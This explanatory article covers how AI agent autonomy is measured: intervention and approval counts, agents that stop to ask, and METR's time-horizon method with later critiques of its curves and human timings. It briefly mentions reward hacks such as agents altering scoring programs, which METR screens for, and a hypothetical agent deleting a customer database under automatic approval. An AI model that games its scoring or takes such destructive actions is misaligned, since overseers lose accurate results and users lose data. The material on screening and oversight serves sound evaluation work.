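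AI-led work can also face checks that intervention counts leave out. Soni reports that in August, Anthropic screened every agent action on its main internal platform before the action ran. The company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. A billion decisions a month is more than 370 a second, so software must have done nearly all the screening. When software blocked an action, it stopped the agent even though no person intervened.

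### A supervisor who always clicks "approve"

Two hypothetical developers give the same agent the same hour of work. Ana keeps the default settings and approves all 40 commands without reading them. Ben turns on automatic approval, watches the changes as they appear and interrupts twice to correct the agent.

Ana intervened 40 times and approved every action by hand, while Ben intervened twice and approved none. These figures make Ana's agent look much less autonomous than Ben's, although it did exactly what it would have done if she had been away. Only the interruption rate makes her agent look more autonomous.

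Real users may well behave like Ana. The programmer Willison writes on his blog that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. This is one reason Anthropic holds that supervision depends on whether someone is in a position to intervene when it matters.

Trumpler and colleagues replaced the human user with a function that approved every request, so that they could count consultations without the answers influencing the agents. This function is equivalent to an inattentive supervisor. The purchasing agent would score 0.35 if it consulted the function on all ten of its tasks and 0.85 if it never did, though its purchases could be identical. The design also undercuts the paper's suggestion that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight, because no agent in the experiment could receive useful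 advice or a refusal.

A careful supervisor of a very good agent would refuse almost nothing, as would a careless one, so counting refusals does not reliably distinguish them. A better test is to plant some commands that a careful person should reject. If Ana approves 19 of 20 planted commands, her approvals provide little control, however many she gives. The planted commands would have to be harmless in practice, and frequent tests might make supervisors more attentive than they normally are.

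### An agent that stops to ask

Suppose the agent repairing the sales report finds that the same fault affected three years of reports that the shop's accountant has already filed. One version of the agent stops and asks whether to change them. Another rewrites them all. The first has one more intervention, a higher consultation rate and one fewer task finished unaided, so it looks less autonomous on all of these measures. It was less autonomous, since it handed a decision to a person, but that doesn't show that it has less *agency*. Before asking, it had to recognise that its instructions didn't cover the filed reports and that this mattered. Anthropic accepts in a footnote that stopping to ask is "itself a form of agency".

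Even by a rough estimate, asking is often sensible. If the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong repair, and undoing it would take an hour, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average. Asking a question that the developer can answer in five minutes would take less time.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped more often than people interrupted it. This suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. Features such as Plan Mode may also affect how often it stops.

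An agent sometimes has little choice about stopping. In the sample of completed turns that Anthropic analysed, Claude made 35% of its stops to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% to seek approval or confirmation before acting. It made another 12% to request missing passwords or access, without which it may have been unable to continue. An agent that could make either of two repairs but asks the user to pick one has chosen to give up some autonomy, whereas an agent that stops because it lacks a password is limited by its permissions.

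A log should record who started each intervention and whether the agent could have continued without it. When the agent asks a question, it would also help to record whether the answer changed what the agent did. If the developer accepts the agent's preferred option 99 times out of 100, most of the questions were probably unnecessary, unless the hundredth answer prevented a very damaging mistake.

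### Model, user and product

In Anthropic's view, an agent's autonomy in real use depends on whether the model pauses for the user's input, how closely the user chooses to supervise it, and the product's default settings.

The claim that all three matter is hard to dispute, since turning off approval prompts is enough to give the same model more autonomy. Trumpler and colleagues similarly treat autonomy as emerging from how an agent and others divide responsibility for a task.

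A stronger version of the claim is that nobody can divide autonomy into separate contributions from the model, the user and the product. Suppose a model can work for 60 minutes before its output needs correcting, its user wants to check every ten minutes, and the product sets no limit. The agent then works alone for ten minutes. A better model would not extend that time, but a more trusting user could extend it to 60 minutes. After that, the model is the limit, and more trust would not help. The effect of each factor depends on the other two, so it makes no sense to attribute, say, 40% of the agent's autonomy to the user.

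Anthropic's data supports the weaker version better than the stronger one. Its comparisons of users by experience don't separate changes in users' behaviour from differences between the people who stay and those who leave. The models and the product also changed over the same months. A factorial experiment could separate these effects. Randomly assigning tasks to the eight combinations of two models, two approval settings and two groups of users would show how much the effect of a better model depends on the setting and the user.

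Despite joint production, evaluators can compare models by keeping the product, tasks and users the same. They may find that one model asks twice as many useful questions as another, or continues without permission more often. Joint production also doesn't settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an agent deletes a customer database under automatic approval, the user chose that setting, but the company decided to offer it and trained the model that didn't stop to ask.

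## Task length: how the time horizon is calculated

Testing agents without human help is one way to compare models apart from the effects of users and products. METR does this to estimate an agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length here is the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI runs. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours may finish a task that takes a person four hours in a fraction of that time. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less, and they often write code in one attempt where a person would write it in stages. A faster chip would shorten the agent's run but leave its horizon unchanged,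 unless the agent had been running out of time.

### Why human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because it was unclear what AI benchmark scores meant in the real world. A model that scores 70% on a set of programming questions might be able to do a day's programming or only ten minutes' worth. Measuring tasks by how long they take an expert puts short questions and long projects on one scale, in a unit that people who have never seen the benchmark can understand.

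Measuring tasks by length also has an empirical basis. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, which would make longer tasks harder for them. METR found that the time an expert needed did strongly predict whether an agent would succeed.

Expert time also has the advantage of being the same whichever agent attempts the task, whereas the number of steps an agent takes can depend on its tools. METR can therefore put models from 2023 and 2026 on the same scale even if they work in quite different ways.

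### Timing the experts

The tasks in METR's first two suites came from three collections: HCAST, RE-Bench and a set of short software tasks called SWAA. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task has to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and work as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean suits a measure based on ratios, since two hours is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. Leaving out failed attempts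 makes tasks look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that including them would raise horizons by 28–47%.

METR's experts know their field but not the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. If the developer who wrote the online shop's sales report could repair it in ten minutes, but a contractor who had never seen the code would need an hour, METR's figure would be close to an hour. METR accepts that its figures probably overestimate how long professionals take to do similar work in their own jobs.

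When a task has no reliable human timing, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, lists 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them.

### Running the agent and checking for cheating

METR first runs a new model on a small development set of tasks, which the staff use to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then calculate the horizon from a separate, larger set, so they don't tune the scaffold on the tasks that produce the score.

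The agent attempts each task in the larger set six times, starting afresh each time, with a limit on tokens and time. Six runs give only a rough success rate for any one task. If the agent's true rate is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6), or about 20 percentage points. This imprecision matters less for the horizon, which is calculated from around 1,000 runs across all the tasks.

METR then looks for *reward hacks*, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the scoring program. It searches for suspicious runs manually, by keyword and with language models. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Without this step, an agent that solved a task in three of six runs and cheated in the other three would be credited with six successes.

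The staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, because a low limit can greatly reduce the estimated horizon, as it did in AISI's cybersecurity tests. METR's whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because the testing software breaks or tasks need repair.

### Fitting the curve

Each run provides two numbers: the expert's time for the task, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic regression to them, which predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is:

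*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time an expert needs and *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how steeply *P* falls with each doubling of task length. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *P* is 1/2.

The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. With only two task lengths, the fit can be done by hand. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of six runs on a 30-minute task and in one of six on a 16-hour task. Its odds of success are 5 to 1 on the first and 1 to 5 on the second, so the 50% point is halfway between the two lengths, counted in doublings. Doubling 30 minutes five times gives 16 hours, so the agent's horizon is two and a half doublings above 30 minutes, or about 2 hours 50 minutes. The midpoint in ordinary hours would be 8 hours 15 minutes.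 The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds per doubling, (ln 5 + ln 5) / 5, or about 0.64.

Now take an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. The formula predicts these success rates:

| Time an expert needs | Doublings from 4 hours | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −3 | 86% |
| 1 hour | −2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 35% |
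| 16 hours | 2 | 23% |

To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1:

0.6 × log₂(4 / *t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

log₂(4 / *t*) ≈ 2.31

4 / *t* ≈ 4.96

*t* ≈ 0.81 hours, or about 48 minutes

The agent with a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task is therefore 80% reliable only on tasks about a fifth as long. With a slope of 1.2 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes. Two agents with equal 50% horizons can thus differ a good deal in how long a task someone could safely give them.

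The 99% horizon in the worked example is 71 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a scoring error made one short task in fifty impossible, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it had estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, had mixed results on another third, and failed every time on the rest, where trying again would not help.

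Such differences between tasks of equal length flatten the curve. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in each minute of expert work, and all tasks were alike in other ways, its 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. With a 50% horizon of four hours, that would be 77 minutes instead of 48. The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes.

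### One task or a thousand

To be meaningful, a time horizon needs a rule for where one task ends and the next begins. METR counts work as a single task if it is coherent, self-contained and can't be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching a ten-million-word text for a few sentences doesn't count as a long task either, because many people could each search a part. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

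In the worked example, an agent with a 77% chance of solving each problem should solve about 770 of the thousand. If the batch were treated as a single 1,000-hour task, the formula would predict a 0.8% chance of success. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but the second applies a curve fitted to connected work to a set of separate problems.

The rule also distinguishes time horizons from agent-hours. Anthropic's DNA search was closer to the ten-million-word text than to a single task thousands of hours long, to the extent that each of its 950 agents could search its own portion of the databases.

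The distinction gets harder to apply as tasks get longer. Cotra, who works at METR, discusses this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Several people couldn't usefully split the work of debugging one failed test, because each step depends on the last. A simple browser game that takes eight hours to build has parts, such as graphics and game logic, but they affect each other so much that one person would probably finish it fastest. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and almost any project that would take one person years should have several people and intermediate goals. A mathematician who works on a single conjecture for a year before a breakthrough may be one of the few exceptions.

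If most very long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an agent may not need a one-year horizon to do a year's work. Cotra considers an extreme version in which agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing the parts. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so well that nobody needed that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

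One of her colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A thousand people would finish the thousand mathematics problems in about an hour, but the mathematician's conjecture might still take them a year. This would better measure how much of the work has to happen in sequence, much as Moonshot's count of critical steps does for teams of agents. But timing a large team on every task would be extremely expensive.

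### From seven months to 3.6

The March 2025 suite, now called TH1, had 170 tasks. METR estimated horizons for models released since 2019 and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour. An exponential curve fitted the growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise towards infinity at a fixed date. METR saw no slowdown, so it had no reason to fit a curve that levels off.

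The January 2026 suite, TH1.1, had 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models with the new suite, and the table shows five of them. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Confidence interval, TH1.1 |
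|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR calculates the intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws random samples from its task groups, individual tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and fits a new curve to each sample. The spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. The horizon changes if a few long tasks appear several times in a sample or not at all. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1, mainly because the new suite had more long tasks.

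The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made growth look faster. The table below converts METR's doubling times into growth over a year, using 2^(365 / doubling time in days). The last row is the figure reported on 20 November 2026 with METR's newest suite, TH2.

| Suite and models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
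| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

In both older suites, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models, so growth has probably sped up. But the doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, switching from TH1 to TH1.1 cut it by a fifth, although the two sets of models mostly overlapped. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

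### A ceiling near 16 hours

METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) describes TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. METR had just estimated a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 3 March, METR corrected an error in the statistical fit that had affected its measurements. Two days later, Cotra put the estimate for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

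That interval overlaps Opus 4.5's, which ran from about 3 to 12 hours. The overlap doesn't show that the two models were equally capable, because they attempted much the same tasks, and an unusually easy set of long tasks would have raised both estimates. Results on individual tasks are more direct evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

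The longest horizons are the most uncertain because the fitted curve has to extend beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its 50% horizon must be over 16 hours, but the estimate depends on the curve's slope. It is about 43 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 69 hours with a slope of 0.4. An agent that solved every task would have no measurable horizon, because its success rate would not fall as tasks got longer.

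On 8 May 2026, METR published an estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and the test did not establish an upper limit. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. It thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement drew on several kinds of evidence and was not a time-horizon estimate.

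### The November 2026 suite

METR needed longer tasks to measure such models. It published its new evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Other new tasks are more open-ended, including some that require judgement, and the models did less well on these than on coding.

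The doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter than the seven months in the March 2025 paper, but most of that change had already appeared by January. TH1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within that interval, so it is compatible with the TH1.1 trend and is not clear evidence of a further acceleration. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the "original plot", which is closer to the later TH1.1 figure than to the seven months METR first published.

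A doubling time can't replace a measured horizon, because any uncertainty in the starting horizon carries over into the projection. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and the longest horizon doubled every 3.6 months, nine months of growth would multiply it by 2^(9 / 3.6), or about 5.7, giving about 68 hours by November. Starting from the ends of the confidence interval instead gives 30 to 373 hours, a twelvefold range even if the growth rate is exactly right.

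Cotra's forecasts show how fast expectations have changed. In January 2026, her median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she expected more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it. She thought agents had already passed 100 hours on a few software tasks with extremely precise specifications, such as writing a compiler. The horizon for software therefore depends partly on how precisely the tasks are specified.

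The model with the highest published horizon may also not be the most capable. METR can't test every release, and its TH1.1 results, last updated in May, had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

### Able to work alone

A time horizon measures what a system could do alone under test conditions. It combines two of the four components of agenticness that Shavit and colleagues listed. Task length represents goal complexity, and the success rate represents independent execution. An evaluator has to fix one to measure the other, so a horizon of four hours has to be reported with its success rate, such as 50%.

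Neither approval settings nor a long record of unattended work affects a system's time horizon. The script that deletes old log files would fail every task in METR's suite, so it has no measurable time horizon.

METR's instructions are also meant to be complete, so an agent should seldom need to ask for clarification. Real work often includes decisions that the instructions don't cover, such as whether to change three years of reports that an accountant has already filed. An agent that would ask before changing those reports could have the same time horizon as one that would rewrite them all without asking.

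The scaffold affects the result. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, where o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, though its scores did not differ significantly. A horizon therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, and a better scaffold might let the same model complete longer tasks than METR's estimate suggests.

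## What the time horizon leaves out

METR publishes the results of individual runs, so other researchers can repeat its analysis with different assumptions. Their work mostly does not overturn the upward trend, but they dispute how much an extra hour of horizon means, whose hours it counts, how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and whether results on test tasks carry over to ordinary work.

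### Equal multiples, unequal steps

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 models. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to bend:

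ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *α* is the model's ability and *β* sets how strongly difficulty affects success. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every model. It can never decrease, but the data otherwise determine its shape. In METR's version, *f* is a straight line.

The fitted *f* was close to straight over most of the range and nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 25-minute task was barely harder for the models than a 3-minute one, so a model would need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

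The human timings may explain some of this. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If someone spends nine minutes of a twelve-minute task this way, the task's length is a poor measure of its difficulty.

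The correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success on held-back tasks better than the straight line did, but most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. METR's published horizons also match the ability scores, *α*, almost perfectly once the scores are rescaled (*R*² = 0.996). The chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

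Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability. Measured in hours of horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, but measured in doublings it would be only about 1.2. Lewis sees no good reason to trust either unit. The two models can still be ranked, but how much better one is, and whether progress is speeding up, depends on the unit chosen.

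METR (2026) had already conceded part of the point about shape in January, before the October paper. It wrote that a flexible curve would be better than its two-parameter one, and that it had kept the simpler method partly because people could understand it easily. Its staff had tried fitting a separate flexible curve for each model and got no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian did get an improvement, by fitting one flexible curve shared by all the models. They also warn that nothing guarantees a straight line beyond the longest existing tasks, which take about 30 hours. If difficulty turned out to be flat between 100 and 1,000 hours, a modest improvement in a model could increase its horizon tenfold.

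### Whose hours?

METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although that time typically comes from about four attempts, only some of them successful, and for 29% of the tasks METR uses an expert's value instead. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the analysis and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A four-hour horizon could then be anything from 1 hour 44 minutes to 9 hours 12 minutes.

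Multiplying every human time by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same.

Witkin gives reasons to think the human completion times are too long. METR recruited its human testers mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour. It also paid bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so most people still earned more by working slowly. When METR gave some issues from its own code to both outside testers and the engineers who maintained that code, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

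METR means its horizons to reflect how long tasks take a newcomer to the project, not a maintainer, so the 5- to 18-fold difference in that last comparison doesn't show an error. But an agent with a four-hour horizon based on an outsider's time might have a horizon of 13 to 48 minutes based on a maintainer's. That difference matters to a company deciding whether to give the agent a job that a maintainer would otherwise do.

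Kwa and colleagues anticipated this kind of criticism and argued that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to agents that can do many software tasks lasting days or weeks. The arithmetic supports them, since a tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings. That would shift the forecast by 23 months at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, or by 12 months at the rate METR found in November, one every 3.6 months.

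Witkin objects that the error may not be the same for all tasks. Experts can save little time on a one-minute task but might save a great deal on a long one. Suppose METR's times are right at one minute and ten times too long at 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between. Each true horizon would then be the published one (in minutes) raised to the power 0.66. Growth would still be exponential, but the doubling time would be about 5.4 months instead of 3.6.

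ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and true growth is faster than the chart shows. He could not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more data. METR did not comment on Witkin's article before it was published.

### A constant chance of failure

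The shape of the curve matters most to anyone who needs an agent to be right more than half the time. METR chose a logistic curve because it fits. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one with a possible explanation behind it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the minutes a human would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

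*P* = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do a day's work does not mean being able to do two days' work. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the half-life *h*, or about 77 minutes when *h* is four hours.

Ord explains that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. He took the good fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The model still allows some recovery, because its failure rate counts only the mistakes that an agent never fixes. For example, when the agent repairing the sales report broke the weekly report, a test failed and the agent undid the change, so that mistake doesn't count. But the model assumes that the failure rate stays the same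 throughout a task, so it can't represent an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it learns its way around a project, or more likely to fail as its history fills up with old attempts.

People did not fit the model. In METR's data, they succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. Under the model, that implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves. He also pointed out that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

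In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change, the Weibull distribution from survival analysis. For a 50% horizon *h* it can be written as

*P* = 2^(−(*t* / *h*)^*κ*)

When *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model. When *κ* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and when it is above 1, the rate rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in February, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably did not have a constant failure rate.

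The table applies the three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours. The Weibull curve has a *κ* of 0.6, and the logistic curve has the slope of 0.6 used in the earlier example.

| | Constant rate | Weibull | METR's logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
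| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 71 seconds |

In Hamilton's data, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, so neither of the last two columns is clearly better supported. The curves nearly agree at middling success rates, where most of the evidence is, but differ at the high success rates that much useful work requires. Ord estimates that, for METR's models, they differ by a factor of 20 at the 99% level.

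METR mostly agrees on this point. In its January note, it said the 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought and is not fully independent of the 50% horizon. The fit uses a single slope for both ends of the curve, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In a second note in March, METR (2026) added that results were becoming more sensitive to methodological choices as fewer tasks remained hard for the models. Correcting one mistake in the fit had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

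### Do agents get safer as they go?

A falling failure rate would be encouraging, since an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be more likely to get through the second. But a curve like Hamilton's can't establish that the rate falls, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's average success rate is 36% on 8-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would imply 13% on 16-hour tasks, but the true average is 25%. The failure rate seems to drop, although it is constant within each kind of task, because the hard tasks contribute almost no successes at these lengths.

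Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity arises whenever an agent's logistic curve puts its 80% horizon at less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Such a curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during a task. The agent in the table is an example, because its 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs can show whether tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. If they do, an agent will tend to pass all its runs on some tasks and fail all its runs on others. Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if success depended only on the model and the task's length. Zhao used this agreement between runs to separate differences among tasks from changes in the failure rate within a task. None of the main analyses found a failure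 rate that clearly fell. The rate appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models in METR's January suite, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

Even the rising rates depend on the assumption that the first hour of a 16-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell to about the level of a short chain.

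The experiment tested small models on sums rather than agent tasks. Still, it shows that success can fall with length largely because there is more to keep track of from the start, rather than because mistakes accumulate. It also suggests recording whether a run is still on course at fixed points instead of only at the end. Without such records, nobody can tell from a time horizon how well an agent recovers from its errors.

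### Messy work and judgement

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways in which their tasks differ from ordinary work. Software scores every result, so the tasks are not very open-ended. No other agents take part, resources are seldom tight, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and the environment changes little unless the agent changes it. They turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. No model they tested in early 2025 succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

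Witkin thinks this figure should have been the headline result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out all tasks of under a minute, which are easiest for models, and messy tasks may also be longer, so the figure may partly reflect length rather than messiness. It is also nearly two years old. His point about leaked answers is stronger. Of the 35 families of HCAST tasks that he could match to METR's records, 11 had published solutions that models may have seen in training.

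METR's main reply is that the trend does not depend on this one set of tasks. Its 2025 paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Each result was noisy, but together they pointed to a similar rate of growth. On questions about videos, however, the time a human needed hardly predicted whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon means little for that kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of paid work.

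Automatic scoring raises a separate problem, because code can pass its tests and still fall short of what a project's maintainers would accept. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. A stricter standard could shorten an agent's time horizon or even leave it undefined. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, the agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, and it would have no 50% horizon. Reviewers presumably reject less of the short, simple work, so the real effect should be smaller, but halving the horizon would still not be a reliable correction.

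The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that test judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models heavily by rewarding answers that a program can check, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for questions such as which research direction to take.

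These two results are the best evidence so far that a model can have a long horizon on software and still have poor judgement. They don't show how large the gap is in hours. A person might take a day to design a good test, but if a model never produces a useful one, there are no successes to fit a curve to. The researchers who rated the designs build such tests for a living, and many competent people might not meet their standard for "useful".

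### Thirty-three times too long?

Companies can check benchmark results against their own work, and OpenAI and Google have both published figures. OpenAI published its figures on 18 November 2026 in its post on research acceleration. Google's are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to 13 October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that the time horizons predicted from benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

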